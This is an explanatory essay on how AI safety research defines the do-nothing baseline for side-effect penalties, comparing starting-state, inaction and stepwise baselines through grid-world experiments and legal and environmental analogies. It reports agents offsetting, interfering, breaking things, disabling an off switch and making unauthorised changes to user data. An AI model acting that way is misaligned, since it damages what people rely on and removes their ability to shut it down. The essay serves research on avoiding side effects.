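# What should count as the do-nothing baseline for an AI system's impact

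## What a baseline is and why "doing nothing" has to be defined

A baseline is the state of the world, real or hypothetical, with which people compare an outcome to judge how much difference someone or something made. The choice of baseline can reverse the answer. Suppose a family leaves ten healthy tomato plants in the garden during a week-long heatwave trip. A neighbour waters them once, on Wednesday, and the family comes home to six living plants. Compared with the garden on the day they left, four plants have died, so the neighbour seems to have failed. But if nobody had watered the plants, all ten would have died, and against that baseline the neighbour saved six. Now suppose a cousin had also come to water the plants that Wednesday, but turned back on seeing wet soil. Without the neighbour, the cousin would have watered them and six would still have survived, so the neighbour made no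 difference.

AI safety researchers have to define "doing nothing" when they try to build systems that do a job without damaging things nearby. Officials face the same problem when they assess a proposed mine or motorway, as do courts when they decide whether carelessness caused an injury. The definition is most explicit in AI, because a machine needs the comparison written out in full.

### A penalty for changing things

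Most of the AI research uses a formal model called a Markov decision process. It has a set of states, each a complete description of the world at one moment, and a set of actions. For every state and action, a rule gives the probability of each possible next state, and a reward is the number the agent collects for taking that action in that state. Time runs in steps, and a discount factor between 0 and 1 makes later rewards count for less. "Markov" means that what happens next depends only on the present state and action, not on how the world reached that state. The agent looks for a policy, a rule for choosing actions, that collects as much discounted reward as possible.

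Anything the reward leaves out counts for nothing. Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, described a robot whose only reward comes from moving a box across a room. If a vase of water stands in its path, the robot will probably knock it over. Its designers could subtract reward for broken vases, but a room holds a great many other things to break, and nobody can list them all. A more general fix is to penalise change to the environment as such. Armstrong and Levinstein (2015), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, had already written down an objective of that shape, the value of the task minus a scaled penalty for impact. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, split the penalty into parts that a designer can choose separately. At each step the agent receives

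r(sₜ, aₜ) − β · d(sₜ₊₁; s′ₜ₊₁)

or, without the time labels, r(s, a) − β·d(s, s′). The first term is the ordinary reward for taking action a in state s. The baseline state s′ is the state with which the designer compares the one the agent has actually brought about. The deviation measure d turns the difference between those two states into a number, and the weight β sets how much reward that number costs.

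The penalty's weight, β, must be low enough that the agent will break eggs to make an omelette, but high enough that it will walk around a vase. Suppose, with invented numbers, that walking through the vase saves time worth 1 unit of reward, an omelette is worth 50, and breaking either the vase or the eggs produces a deviation of 0.2, which the penalty counts once. If β is 20, the penalty for each breakage is 4, so the agent walks around the vase and still cooks. If β is 2, the penalty is only 0.4, so the agent breaks the vase. If β is 300, the penalty is 60, so the agent doesn't make the omelette. In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, Victoria Krakovna suggested starting with a high weight and lowering it until the agent begins to do something, but admitted that a designer who lowers it in large steps could skip the useful range. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026)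 replaces the fixed weight with one that the system recalibrates as it runs, which yields formal guarantees on how often violations occur.

### Three baselines

Defining the baselines requires an action that stands for doing nothing, called the no-op. Krakovna and colleagues give it the same effect as switching the agent off for one time step. The symbol sₜ⁽ᵏ⁾ denotes the state at time t if the agent follows its own policy up to time k and takes only no-ops after that.

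The starting-state baseline sets s′ₜ = s₀, the world as it was when the agent began. The inaction baseline sets s′ₜ = sₜ⁽⁰⁾, the world as it would be now if the agent had done nothing since the start. *Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) introduced the stepwise baseline, which sets s′ₜ = sₜ⁽ᵗ⁻¹⁾, the world as it would be now if the agent had replaced only its latest action with doing nothing.

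An office robot makes the difference concrete. Somebody switches it on at nine. By ten it has washed the floor, a clerk has left a cup on a desk, the hands of the wall clock have gone round, and with its latest action the robot has pushed a chair aside. Under the starting-state baseline all four changes count as deviation, the clock included. Under the inaction baseline the floor and the chair count, since the cup and the clock would be as they are without the robot. Under the stepwise baseline only the chair counts. (The clean floor is the robot's task, and it still counts as deviation under the inaction baseline. Only the reward and the weight β separate wanted changes from unwanted ones.)

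Turner and colleagues connect each baseline with an assumption about what keeps the world in good order, and each baseline has a known flaw. The starting-state baseline suits a world that was already well arranged when the agent arrived, but it can reward interference, in which the agent stops changes that people or nature would have made. The inaction baseline suits a world that was heading somewhere good when the agent arrived, but it can reward offsetting, in which the agent undoes its own earlier effects, including good ones. The stepwise baseline suits a world in which people keep adjusting to what the agent has done, so the present, including the agent's effects, is the sensible point of comparison. It misses delayed harm unless designers add an inaction rollout, a prediction of what follows from a given state if the agent does nothing from then on.

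### Two ways to measure the difference

The obvious way to measure deviation is as a distance between two descriptions of the world, but this depends heavily on how the designer writes those descriptions. Amodei and colleagues noted that a spinning fan could be represented as a constant environment or as a constantly changing one. Two later measures are based instead on what the agent could still do from each state.

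Relative reachability asks how many states the agent can no longer reach, or can reach only with more effort. The reachability R(x; y) of state y from state x is the expected value of a discount factor raised to the number of steps that the best route takes, and it is 0 if no route exists. The measure is then

d(s; s′) = the average, over all states y, of max(R(s′; y) − R(s; y), 0).

With a discount factor of 0.9, a state two steps away from the baseline has a reachability of 0.81. If the agent's actions have put that state five steps away, its reachability is 0.59 and the loss is 0.22. If they have made it permanently unreachable, the loss is 0.81. Because the measure averages the loss over all states, breaking a hundred vases gets a larger penalty than breaking one. The simpler test of whether the agent can get back to the baseline state gives the maximum penalty in both cases.

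Attainable utility measures impact by how well the agent could pursue various goals, rather than which states it could reach. The designer picks a set of other reward functions and, for each one, compares the most reward the agent could collect from the actual state with the most it could collect from the baseline state. The deviation is the average absolute difference, so gains in ability count as well as losses. The goals need not be sensible. In the small grid worlds that Turner and colleagues used, five randomly generated reward functions were enough to produce cautious behaviour, which suggests that breaking things tends to interfere with many goals at once.

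### Projects and injuries

Before a public body approves a road or a power station, an environmental review describes how the project would affect its surroundings and what would happen to them without it. The EU (2011) directive calls for a description of the current state of the environment, which it terms the "baseline scenario", and an outline of how that environment would probably change without the project, as far as this can be assessed with reasonable effort. In the terms used above, the first is a starting-state baseline and the second is something like an inaction baseline. Reviews under US federal law include a no-action alternative, which describes what would happen if the agency did not adopt the proposal, though "no action" becomes ambiguous when the thing under review is already running.

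In negligence cases, courts use the but-for test to decide whether a defendant's carelessness caused an injury. They ask whether the harm would have occurred without the defendant's conduct. If a driver looking at a phone hits a child who ran out between parked cars, and an attentive driver could not have stopped in time either, the inattention does not count as a cause under this test. Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, put much the same question into mathematical form, and their medical example shows why averages cannot answer it. Half the patients with a certain disease die if untreated. One treatment cures 60% and does nothing for the rest, half of whom recover anyway, so 80% survive. Another cures 80% and kills 20%, so the survival rate is the same. Nobody who dies after the first treatment would have lived without it, but half of those killed by the second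 would have, so the second treatment harms one patient in ten.

### Three choices

Anyone making this kind of comparison has to decide when the comparison world branches off from the real one, and what the agent and everyone else do in it.

The point at which the scenarios with and without an action diverge can determine what counts as an effect. In guidelines on the economics of new rules, the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA, 2010) told its analysts that the two scenarios might diverge on the day a requirement becomes enforceable, or earlier if firms change their behaviour because they expect the rule. Suppose a factory fits filters a year before the deadline for this reason. If the analyst has the scenarios diverge at the deadline, the baseline already includes the filters, and the rule appears to have no cost and no effect on pollution. Krakovna pointed out on the AXRP podcast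 that when an AI system acts continuously, a world in which it did nothing from the start becomes less and less like the actual one, which makes it a strange baseline.

In the comparison world, the agent is supposed to do nothing. This is easy to define in a grid world, where the designer has put a no-op on the list of actions. Elsewhere, as Krakovna put it in the same interview, doing nothing is "not so well defined". To use an example from Amodei and colleagues, a robot that suddenly stops while carrying a heavy box is not being passive. Armstrong and Levinstein avoided no-ops by comparing with a world in which nobody ever succeeds in turning the AI on. That world differs from one in which the AI is on but idle because, as Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021) observed in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, the mere presence of an idle agent can affect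 its surroundings. For example, an idle robot can block a corridor.

Researchers also disagree about what the baseline is for. Lindner and colleagues argue that it should be a safe policy, and they object to using inaction because an agent already driving on a highway would probably crash if it did nothing. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017) similarly warns that inaction leads to bad outcomes in some cases. In *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (2020), Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues instead treat the baseline as what happens by default, good or bad, and use it to filter out harms that the agent did not cause. Both positions seem right about their own cases. The default works as a filter when the agent enters a situation that was already unfolding without it. It works badly once other people depend on the agent, because penalizing departures from the default then discourages necessary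 actions such as steering the car. Outside AI, too, the comparison is often with a specific alternative action. Richens and colleagues would compare a drug with a placebo, and a negligent medical decision with standard clinical practice rather than with a world without doctors.

A baseline also has to specify what people would do if the AI stayed off. Armstrong and Levinstein imagined sending the AI's start signal through an unstable gas, so that there would be a tiny chance of the AI staying off. They conceded in a footnote that if the signal failed, the people in charge would probably just try again. Unless the designers rule out a second attempt, the baseline world will probably contain the same AI, started slightly later.

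The baseline depends partly on what people would do without the agent. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) treats the agent's absence as a separate rule for how the world changes, under which people carry on with their work. In the paper's toy grid, with its chosen parameters, the world without the agent has a value of about 7.8, of which roughly 4.1 comes from the favourable state the agent would find on arrival and 3.7 from improvements people would go on to make. An agent that achieved a value of 6 would look helpful compared with the starting state held still, but it would have done damage compared with the world people would have built without it.

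The three practices settle these choices differently because they use the comparison for different purposes, so a difference need not mean that one of them is wrong. An impact penalty is meant to steer an agent, so designers can judge its baseline by the behaviour it produces, and a comparison world that could never have come about may work well. An environmental review informs people before they decide. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA)*, US courts came to read the main federal statute as procedural, meaning that it requires agencies to consider the effects of their proposals and inform the public. The review's forecast therefore has to be realistic, and a large predicted impact is information rather than a penalty. A negligence court decides who should pay for one past injury, so it can ask a narrow question about one person's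 conduct that would be of little help in planning a dam.

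## Sushi and a vase on a conveyor belt: the starting state and the world without the agent's actions

Armstrong and Levinstein wanted a definition of low impact that would still hold for an AI far more capable than the people who built it. Someone who asks such an AI to filter spam doesn't want it to shut down the internet. In their definition, X is the event that the AI's switch-on signal gets through, and ¬X is the event that the signal fails and the AI stays off. The AI has low impact if the world given X is "not too dissimilar" from the world given ¬X.

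The signal must have a tiny chance of failure because the definition uses conditional probabilities. A probability conditional on an event that can't happen is undefined, because computing it means dividing by zero. Any failure rate above zero gives the same comparison, whether it is one in ten or one in a billion, so the designers can define the world without the AI and still use the AI almost every time.

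They also suggested putting the AI in a sealed box to keep people outside from seeing whether it is running, not to contain it. That way, the two worlds differ only because of what the AI decides, not because of how people react to its existence.

### Air pressure in Dhaka

If we take "impact" literally, nothing has a low impact. The positions of some particles depend on whether the signal passes, and those differences grow. Armstrong and Levinstein imagine an AI that makes breakfast for a capricious voter on the day of a very close election. The voter eats apricots instead of biscuits, and partly for that reason votes for Alice, who wins. They don't want to count this as high impact, since many small things could have swung the result. A change should count if someone could have predicted it from knowing that the AI was on.

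Their main proposal is to describe the world by a very long list of rough variables. Examples are the air pressure in Dhaka, the night-time brightness of the South Pole, the rotation speed of Jupiter's moon Io and the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange, with millions or billions more. Two worlds that agree on every variable count as the same world. If V stands for one complete set of values, the penalty is

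R = the maximum, over all V, of |P(V | X) − P(V | ¬X)|.

The formula needs a rough description of the world because a fully detailed one either contains a running AI or doesn't, so one of the two probabilities would always be zero. For the same reason, the list of variables has to leave out anything tied directly to the AI, such as its own electricity consumption. It can include a whole county's consumption if the AI's share is too small to distinguish from normal variation. Nobody has to measure these variables, because the AI only estimates them. The hope is that an AI can't gain much power without disturbing some of them.

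As written, the formula can give a large change almost no penalty. Suppose the variables were 100 independent coin tosses. With the AI off, every combination has a probability of 2⁻¹⁰⁰. If the AI fixed half the coins to land heads, no combination would have a probability above 2⁻⁵⁰, so the penalty would be about 10⁻¹⁵. The problem gets worse with more variables, because real variables are noisy and any one combination becomes extremely unlikely. Armstrong and Levinstein mention that softer versions of the formula could work. In *Low-impact agency*, Naiff and Goel (2023) avoid this problem by defining the penalty as the expected size of the largest change in any single variable.

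The choice of variables is harder to fix. Naiff and Goel relay an argument against simply choosing large physical objects. If an AI's actions slightly unbalance the Earth, the planets' orbits will have shifted noticeably in a billion years, and killing everyone is trivial compared with that amount of displaced mass. So the list of variables has to reflect what people care about, which is part of what Armstrong and Levinstein had hoped to avoid specifying.

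Armstrong and Levinstein also worried that a strict penalty would leave the AI unable to do anything useful, because news that it had done something might affect economic policy or the future of AI. Some of their remedies change the comparison world. In one, an asteroid is heading for Earth and a laser needs two coordinates to hit it. One AI computes the first coordinate and another AI the second, and each has to keep its impact low only in worlds where the other stayed off. In those worlds the laser misses anyway, so providing a correct coordinate changes very little. Both AIs therefore provide theirs, and the laser hits. The scheme fails if the AIs can observe each other. It also shows that actions that are each low-impact by this definition can have a large impact together, which they list among the known risks of their approach.

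### From "never switched on" to "does nothing"

Krakovna and colleagues mention the world where the agent is never switched on as one way to define inaction, but they use a simpler definition, a policy that takes the no-op at every step. This is easy to compute in a grid world, because a simulator can start from a copy of the initial state and apply no-ops to get the state at any later time. A grid world has no operators who might try to switch the agent on again and no news about AI to spread, so the simpler definition loses very little.

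In experiments published in 2018 and revised in 2019, Krakovna and colleagues tested each of the three baselines with relative reachability, attainable utility and unreachability as deviation measures. Unreachability, 1 − R(s; s′), measures how hard it is for the agent to get from the actual state to the baseline state. The researchers also varied whether distance mattered (a discount factor of 0.99 or no discounting) and whether gains counted as deviation along with losses.

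The agent learned by tabular Q-learning, which means it kept a table estimating the reward that would follow each action in each state, and corrected the estimates as it went. Each run lasted 10,000 episodes. The agent began by acting at random, did so less and less over the first 9,000 episodes, and not at all in the last 1,000. The researchers averaged the results over 20 random seeds. For each penalty, they tried eight values of the weight β, from 0.1 to 300, and kept the one that did best on a score hidden from the agent. This score was 1 for the behaviour the designers wanted and 0 for the behaviour they feared.

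Because of that tuning, each penalty's result comes from its best weight, so a penalty that scored 0 had failed at all eight. A good result is weaker evidence, because a designer who had a score to tune with could train the agent on that score and wouldn't need a penalty.

### The diner's lunch

The Sushi environment is a small restaurant with a conveyor belt. A dish moves one square to the right every time the agent acts, and a hungry person eats it if it reaches the end. The agent gets a reward of 50 for reaching a goal square, which ends the episode. The agent can reach the goal in the same number of steps whether it leaves the dish alone or knocks it off the belt by stepping into its square.

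With no penalty, the agent left the sushi alone most of the time and scored 0.8. With a penalty that used the starting-state baseline and either relative reachability or attainable utility, it took the person's sushi off the belt and scored 0. Once someone eats the sushi, the agent can no longer reach any state in which it exists. Those states were reachable from the starting state, so this counts as a loss under relative reachability. The loss is smaller if the sushi is sitting beside the belt, because the agent can still reach many of those states. Attainable utility gives the same result because every goal that involves the sushi becomes impossible when someone eats it.

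Unreachability avoided this failure only because its penalty had no effect on the agent's choice. In this environment the agent can't get back to the starting state whatever it does, so the penalty stays at its maximum of 1 on either route. The penalty also failed to distinguish between the agent's options in another environment, where the agent has to push a box out of its way. Pushing the box into a corner, where it stays for good, carried the same penalty as pushing it aside, where the agent could still move it. With unreachability, the agent scored 0 there under all three baselines.

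The inaction baseline avoids this problem. The person eats the sushi in the comparison world too, so the meal doesn't count as a deviation. All the penalties that used the inaction or stepwise baseline scored close to the best possible.

Sushi clearly shows which way a penalty pushes the agent, but not how strongly. Both routes take equally long, so even a very small penalty decides between them, and the result doesn't show whether the agent would take a longer route to stop someone from eating.

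### The vase that was going to break

The Vase environment also has a belt, which carries a vase that breaks if it reaches the end. The agent earns a reward of 50 for taking the vase off the belt. An episode lasts 20 steps, and the designers want the agent to take the vase off and then leave it alone.

With the inaction baseline and most of the deviation measures, the agent took the vase off the belt, collected the reward of 50, and put the vase back to break. The vase would have broken if the agent had done nothing, so while it stands safely on the floor, the world differs from the baseline and the agent keeps receiving a penalty.

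For example, suppose that under the inaction baseline, the agent receives a penalty of 2 for every step of deviation. Under the stepwise baseline, it receives a single penalty of 2 for each move that changes what will happen to the vase.

| What the agent does | Reward | Inaction penalty | Total | Stepwise penalty | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never touches the vase | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Takes it off and leaves it safe for 18 steps | 50 | 36 | 14 | 2 | 48 |
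| Takes it off and puts it back after 2 steps | 50 | 4 | 46 | 4 | 46 |

Changing the weight doesn't help, because the agent gets the reward once, for an event, while the penalty continues for as long as the result lasts. With a penalty of only 0.02 per step of deviation, the agent would score 49.64 by leaving the vase safe and 49.96 by putting it back. With a penalty of 3 per step, it would score −4 by leaving the vase safe, which is worse than never touching it, and still score 44 by putting it back. A designer could instead give a reward of 3 for every step on which the vase is safe. With a penalty of 2 per step, the agent would then do better to leave it safe, but this only protects effects that the designer thought of rewarding.

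One version of reachability did avoid the problem under the inaction baseline. It treated each state as either reachable or not, regardless of distance, and counted only losses of reachability. (Krakovna and colleagues call counting only losses "truncation", and it is the "max(…, 0)" in the formula for relative reachability.) After taking the vase off the belt, the agent could still put it back and let it break, so it could reach every state that it could have reached from the baseline. There was therefore no penalty for the agent to offset by putting the vase back.

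Changing either feature brings the penalty back. With a discount factor of 0.99, a state with a broken vase five steps away has a reachability of about 0.95, while in the baseline the vase is already broken and the reachability is 1. If gains also count, the agent is penalized for being able to reach states with an intact vase, which it couldn't have reached from the baseline. Attainable utility also led to offsetting when gains counted. When they didn't, the agent avoided offsetting some of the time, which Krakovna and colleagues attribute to the learning process not having converged.

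A penalty that ignores distance doesn't penalize reversible changes, so an agent with that penalty could leave every door in the building open. In a further test, counting only losses led the agent to disable an off switch. Krakovna and colleagues recommend the stepwise baseline for designers who want to discourage reversible changes too. Every penalty that used this baseline did well in Vase, because the agent is penalized once for each change, at the same moment as it gets the reward.

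The starting-state baseline did well in Vase for the same reason that it failed in Sushi. Each belt carries something towards an irreversible event that will happen unless the agent steps in. The event is a person's lunch in Sushi and an accident in Vase, but neither baseline distinguishes between them. An agent compared with the starting state has a reason to prevent both. An agent compared with inaction isn't blamed for letting either happen, but is penalized for preventing one. That seems to me the wrong way round for the vase, where the harm would have happened anyway, and right for the sushi. Neither baseline gets both cases right for the right reason.

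Offsetting does more damage outside a grid world, where other people respond to what the agent has done. Some offsetting is harmless or even welcome, as when a robot closes a door it opened. But Naiff and Goel point out that the inaction baseline gives an agent a reason to reverse an old change even when people have since made decisions that depend on it. For example, a robot might repair a footbridge, after which children start walking to school across it and the bus company drops the route. If the robot then takes the bridge down, it brings the world closer to the baseline in one respect but leaves the children without the bridge or the bus.

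### When people have already arranged the room

The case for the starting state is stronger than Sushi suggests. Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2019), in *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World*, start from the fact that robots usually arrive in places where people have already been living or working. If there is an unbroken vase in the middle of a busy room, people have probably been walking around it. The room already suits its occupants, and a careless change is more likely to spoil it than to improve it. Shah and colleagues think this is also why doing nothing seems safe.

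Marklund and colleagues give a similar argument using the computer game Minecraft, in which players build things out of blocks. They imagine a world of a billion cells, each holding one of 440 types of block, in which someone has spent a long time building a city. A world picked at random from the possible arrangements would almost certainly contain no city or anything else worth having. They call the value of a world unrelated to anyone's preferences the orthogonal value, and they grade a disaster by how far it moves the outcome from the value of the world without the agent towards the orthogonal value. In their toy grid those two values are about 7.8 and 0, so an agent that achieved 3.9 would have gone halfway. The Minecraft case is an informal argument, not an experiment, but it explains why a starting state that people have shaped deserves some weight.

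Shah and colleagues don't conclude that the robot should keep the room as it is. They use the starting state as evidence of what people want. Their algorithm assumes that a person, Alice, has been acting in the room for a certain number of steps, usually choosing actions that serve her preferences. For each candidate set of preferences θ it computes

p(s₀ | θ) = the sum, over every history that ends in s₀, of p(history | θ),

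where s₀ is the state that the robot finds. It picks the θ that makes this state most probable and adds those preferences to the reward that the designer wrote down.

They tested this in small environments against two penalties, one for any departure from the features of the starting state and one based on relative reachability with the inaction baseline. In one environment, a toy train runs along a track and breaks if the robot steps on it. The robot with the starting-state penalty broke the train immediately, because a broken train stays in the same place. So interference can involve much more than choosing between two equally good routes. The relative reachability penalty prevented this, since breaking the train is irreversible. Shah and colleagues' own method also prevented it, giving no weight to the train's position because the position didn't help explain what Alice had done.

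In another environment, a train needs a new battery every ten steps, and one of the two batteries has already been used. When the designer rewarded the robot only for reaching a door, both penalties discouraged it from using the remaining battery, so the train stopped. With the inference method, the robot used that battery to keep the train running, as Alice had evidently done with the first.

Krakovna and colleagues expected the method to cause interference in changing environments because it relies on the starting state. The train is some evidence against that. But a train moving along its track isn't much like sushi that is about to be eaten, which is an irreversible change that somebody wants. Shah and colleagues didn't test a case like that.

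The paper describes other limits of the method. In one test the vase stood far from any route that Alice would have taken, so its survival was no evidence that she cared about it, and the robot broke it. With either penalty, the robot left the vase intact. Oddly, the robot using the paper's method also left it intact when it was less sure where Alice had started, because it then considered routes on which she might have hit the vase. The robot also has to assume how long Alice has been at work. If it assumes 100 steps and finds two apples in her basket, it concludes that she doesn't much want apples, because otherwise she would have picked more.

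Some good features of the world aren't the result of anyone's actions. People need oxygen, but nobody arranged the atmosphere, so the algorithm wouldn't learn from human behaviour that oxygen matters. Marklund and colleagues use the same example to support the undisturbed world as a baseline. Humans evolved to suit the existing air, so leaving it alone serves them even if nobody chose it. A plain penalty for changing the starting state would also protect the oxygen, so the example shows a problem with inferring what matters from Alice's actions, not with using the starting state as a baseline.

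The more basic difficulty is that a room, like the Minecraft city, can suit people and still be unfinished. People also tend to call for help when something has gone wrong. When a repair robot arrives in a flooded kitchen, nobody chose or wants the water on the floor, so the argument from lived-in rooms gives the robot no reason to leave it there.

### Beyond small grids

Nobody appears to have published a full rerun of the three-baseline comparison in a richer environment in 2025 or 2026. Learning from the starting state had already moved beyond grids in 2021, when Lindner, Shah and colleagues trained models to work backwards from a single state to the actions that probably led to it. Their paper, *Learning What To Do by Simulating the Past*, reproduced particular skills in MuJoCo, a physics simulator. This showed that the inference can scale, but the experiments tested skill imitation rather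 than whether an agent avoids side effects.

The recent experiment most similar to the Vase experiment is in *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism* (Tong, Lu and colleagues, 2025), which also uses a small grid but replaces the table with a neural network. The set-up comes from a Chinese story about a boy, Sima Guang, who smashes a large water vat to save a child who has fallen in. The researchers argue for the stepwise baseline but don't test the other two. In one layout, the occupied vat stands in the agent's way. An agent rewarded only for reaching its goal quickly smashed the vat and freed the person in 98.7% of episodes, because that was the shortest route. When the researchers added a penalty for side effects, the figure fell to 0.3%. It rose to 99.8% when they also added a separate reward for improving the trapped person's prospects. So a penalty can discourage worthwhile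 damage even with the baseline that did best in Krakovna and colleagues' experiments.

Researchers who test software agents now often use simpler comparisons. *When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database* (2026) scores damage by comparing the database before and after each trial, allowing for changes the task required. This starting-state comparison works well as long as only the agent makes changes, the same condition that Krakovna and colleagues attached to the starting-state baseline. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) checks each change an agent makes to emails, calendars and support tickets against a list of what the user authorised. This requires no do-nothing world, and changes made by others don't count against the agent. Across 11 models and 201 tasks, 15.2% of runs included an unauthorised change.

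*Can You Undo It?* (2026) shows how a before-and-after comparison can miss damage when someone else is also making changes. It tested recovery with real tools for Git, which tracks versions of files, and SQLite, a database program. Suppose an agent adds a table to a database, another user adds a row to it, and the agent then undoes its work by deleting the table. The comparison misses the loss of the user's row because the database looks exactly as it did at the start. The inaction baseline would probably miss it too, since nobody can add a row to a table that never existed. The stepwise baseline would catch it, because the row was still there just before the agent deleted the table.

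## A car at a red light: comparing each action with a pause

Turner and colleagues introduced the stepwise baseline to remove the incentive to put a rescued vase back on its conveyor belt. The agent compares each action with a pause, a single no-op, from its current state. It therefore receives a penalty for each change only once, and it receives none for doing nothing, because the action and the pause then have the same result.

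Turner and colleagues were thinking of designers who expect to make mistakes. The designers write a reward function, the agent optimizes it, the designers see what went wrong and correct the function, and the agent starts again. Correcting the reward can redirect a factory robot that went to the wrong place, but it can't undo the damage if the robot broke an expensive machine on the way. Nobody knows yet what the corrected reward function will be, so Turner and colleagues wanted the robot to stay able to pursue many different goals. Spilled paint gets in the way of every goal that needs a clean floor, and the designers may well settle on one of those goals.

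### The penalty and its scale

To measure deviation they used attainable utility, with a set of other reward functions as auxiliary goals. Let Qᵢ(s, a) be the most discounted reward that the agent could expect on goal i if it took action a in state s and then did as well as it could. Let ∅ be the no-op. The penalty is

Penalty(s, a) = the sum, over all auxiliary goals i, of |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|.

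The size of this sum means little by itself, because multiplying a reward function by a thousand also multiplies its Q-values by a thousand, without changing which behaviour is best. Before applying the weight β, Turner and colleagues therefore divide the sum by the total of the Qᵢ(s, ∅), which is how much the agent could collect on the auxiliary goals after a pause.

Suppose that after a pause the agent could collect 6 on one auxiliary goal and 4 on the other. If it pushes a crate into a corner, the figures become 3 and 5. The penalty is 3 + 1 = 4, or 0.4 after the division, and with a weight of 0.67 it lowers the agent's reward by about 0.27. A step to one side that changes the figures to 5.9 and 4.1 lowers the reward by only about 0.01.

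The division also gives designers an upper limit for the weight, β. In most of Turner and colleagues' grid worlds, the agent earned 1 for reaching a goal square, which ended the episode. It could then earn nothing on any auxiliary goal, so the penalty for finishing equaled the divisor. Dividing gave 1, and multiplying by the weight left a net reward of 1 − β. This is negative for any weight above 1, so at those weights the agent never finished.

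### Five small grids

In 2019 Turner and colleagues tested the design with an ablation study, which changes one part of a method at a time to see what that part contributes. They used five grid worlds. In one, a crate blocks the way, and the shortest route pushes it into a corner for good. In another, a person paces across the agent's path. A third has a vase on a belt and a reward for saving it. In a fourth, a pallet is moving towards a person and the agent can block it, which stands for getting in the way of people's work. (The fifth tests whether the agent disables its own off switch, which raises separate problems.)

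The agent earned 1 for completing its task. A hidden score also subtracted 2 if the side effect occurred, so completing the task but causing the side effect scored −1. Each trial used 30 auxiliary goals, each of which gave every state a random reward between 0 and 1, so the goals were unrelated to crates or people. The agents with a penalty planned nine steps ahead, using a perfect model of the grid.

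| Penalty | Baseline | Crate | Pacing person | Vase (offsetting) | Pallet (interference) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | none | fails | fails | passes | passes |
| Attainable utility | starting state | passes | passes | passes | fails |
| Attainable utility | inaction | passes | passes | fails | passes |
| Attainable utility | stepwise | passes | passes | passes | passes |
| Relative reachability | inaction | passes | passes | fails | passes |

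The agent with no penalty passed the vase and pallet tests. It had no reason to put the vase back or to block the pallet, so the penalty caused both of those failures. Turner and colleagues expected relative reachability to pass every test too if it used the stepwise baseline and counted gains along with losses. We can therefore learn more from the study about baselines than about which deviation measure is better.

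A baseline can pass a handful of grids and still have a fault that a single other grid would prove. The stepwise baseline turned out to fail when the agent has to start something harmful on the way to its goal and then stop it, which none of these grids requires.

### Harm that arrives later

Suppose an agent drops a vase from a tall building. Just after the drop, the vase is intact in the air, and if the agent had paused instead, it would still be holding the intact vase. One step later, the agent again compares its action with a pause, but this pause begins after the vase has started falling. The vase hits the pavement in both cases, so the agent never receives a penalty for breaking it.

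This example works best against a penalty that compares descriptions of the world. A penalty based on what the agent could still do would probably apply to the fall, because once the vase is out of reach, the agent can't achieve any goal that needs it. But the agent can avoid that penalty too if it puts the vase on a slow conveyor belt. This hardly changes what the agent can do, because it could still take the vase off at the next step. At every later step, including the last one at which the agent could save the vase, pausing would also leave the vase on the belt, so the agent isn't penalized for leaving it there.

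Inaction rollouts repair this. The agent predicts what would follow if it took the action and then paused indefinitely, and what would follow if it paused from the beginning. The vase breaks in the first prediction and survives in the second, so the agent pays when it puts the vase on the belt. Turner and colleagues compare the two predictions at a single later step, which misses any harm that happens after it. Krakovna and colleagues compare them at every later step and give the near future more weight. For each goal, they replace the value of a state with

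(1 − γ) × (V₀ + γV₁ + γ²V₂ + …),

where γ is the discount factor and Vₖ is the value of the state that the world would reach after k pauses. Take a goal with a value of 1 while the vase is intact and 0 once it has broken, a discount factor of 0.9, and a belt that breaks the vase two steps from now. The formula gives 0.1 × (1 + 0.9) = 0.19 for the vase on the belt and 1 for the vase left on its shelf. The simple version would see no difference between them, and now there is a difference of 0.81.

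### Through the red light

Rollouts penalize the agent for delayed harm as soon as it sets the harm in motion. Krakovna later used the example of a car to show that this isn't enough. The agent drives the car along a straight road from A to B and gets its reward at B. Once the car has accelerated, it keeps its speed, so the car keeps moving if the agent pauses. There is a red light along the road, and a pedestrian is crossing. The agent should accelerate, brake at the light, wait, and accelerate again.

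If the agent pauses at A, the car stays parked and the pedestrian is unhurt. If it accelerates and then pauses indefinitely, the car goes through the red light and hits the pedestrian. The agent therefore incurs the penalty for the collision as soon as it accelerates, even if it intends to stop, because in the rollout it never brakes.

At the light, the baseline is recalculated with the car already moving. A pause now means the agent takes no action and the car keeps going and hits the pedestrian, so driving on matches the baseline and incurs no penalty. Braking saves the pedestrian, which is a large departure from the baseline. If the penalty counts every difference, as attainable utility does, the agent receives a second penalty for stopping.

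Suppose that reaching B is worth 100, the penalty for the difference between an injured and an unhurt pedestrian is 30, and nothing else matters. An agent that runs the light scores 70, one that stops scores 40, and one that never leaves A scores 0. If the designer raises the penalty to 120, the scores become −20, −140 and 0, so the car stays parked. No size of penalty makes stopping the best choice. If the penalty counted only losses, braking would add no penalty and both trips would score 70, but an agent that discounts future reward would still prefer to run the light because it would arrive sooner.

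The inaction baseline handles this case correctly. In its comparison world, the car stays parked at A and the pedestrian is never hurt, so the agent is penalized if a collision happens and avoids that penalty if it stops.

The car is a thought experiment, but the conclusion follows from the definitions. A real designer would include pedestrians in the reward function, but the pedestrian here stands for whatever the designer forgot, which the penalty is meant to protect.

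Part of the problem is the assumption that the agent will do nothing after its next action. Lindner and colleagues object that a robot judged this way can take off for a jump but can't plan to land. They suggest that rollouts might follow the agent's own policy instead. A car whose policy was to brake at the light would then no longer be penalized for a collision when it set off. But it would still be penalized for braking if the impact measure counted gains as well as losses, because the baseline at the light would still include the collision.

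### When an agent should undo its own work

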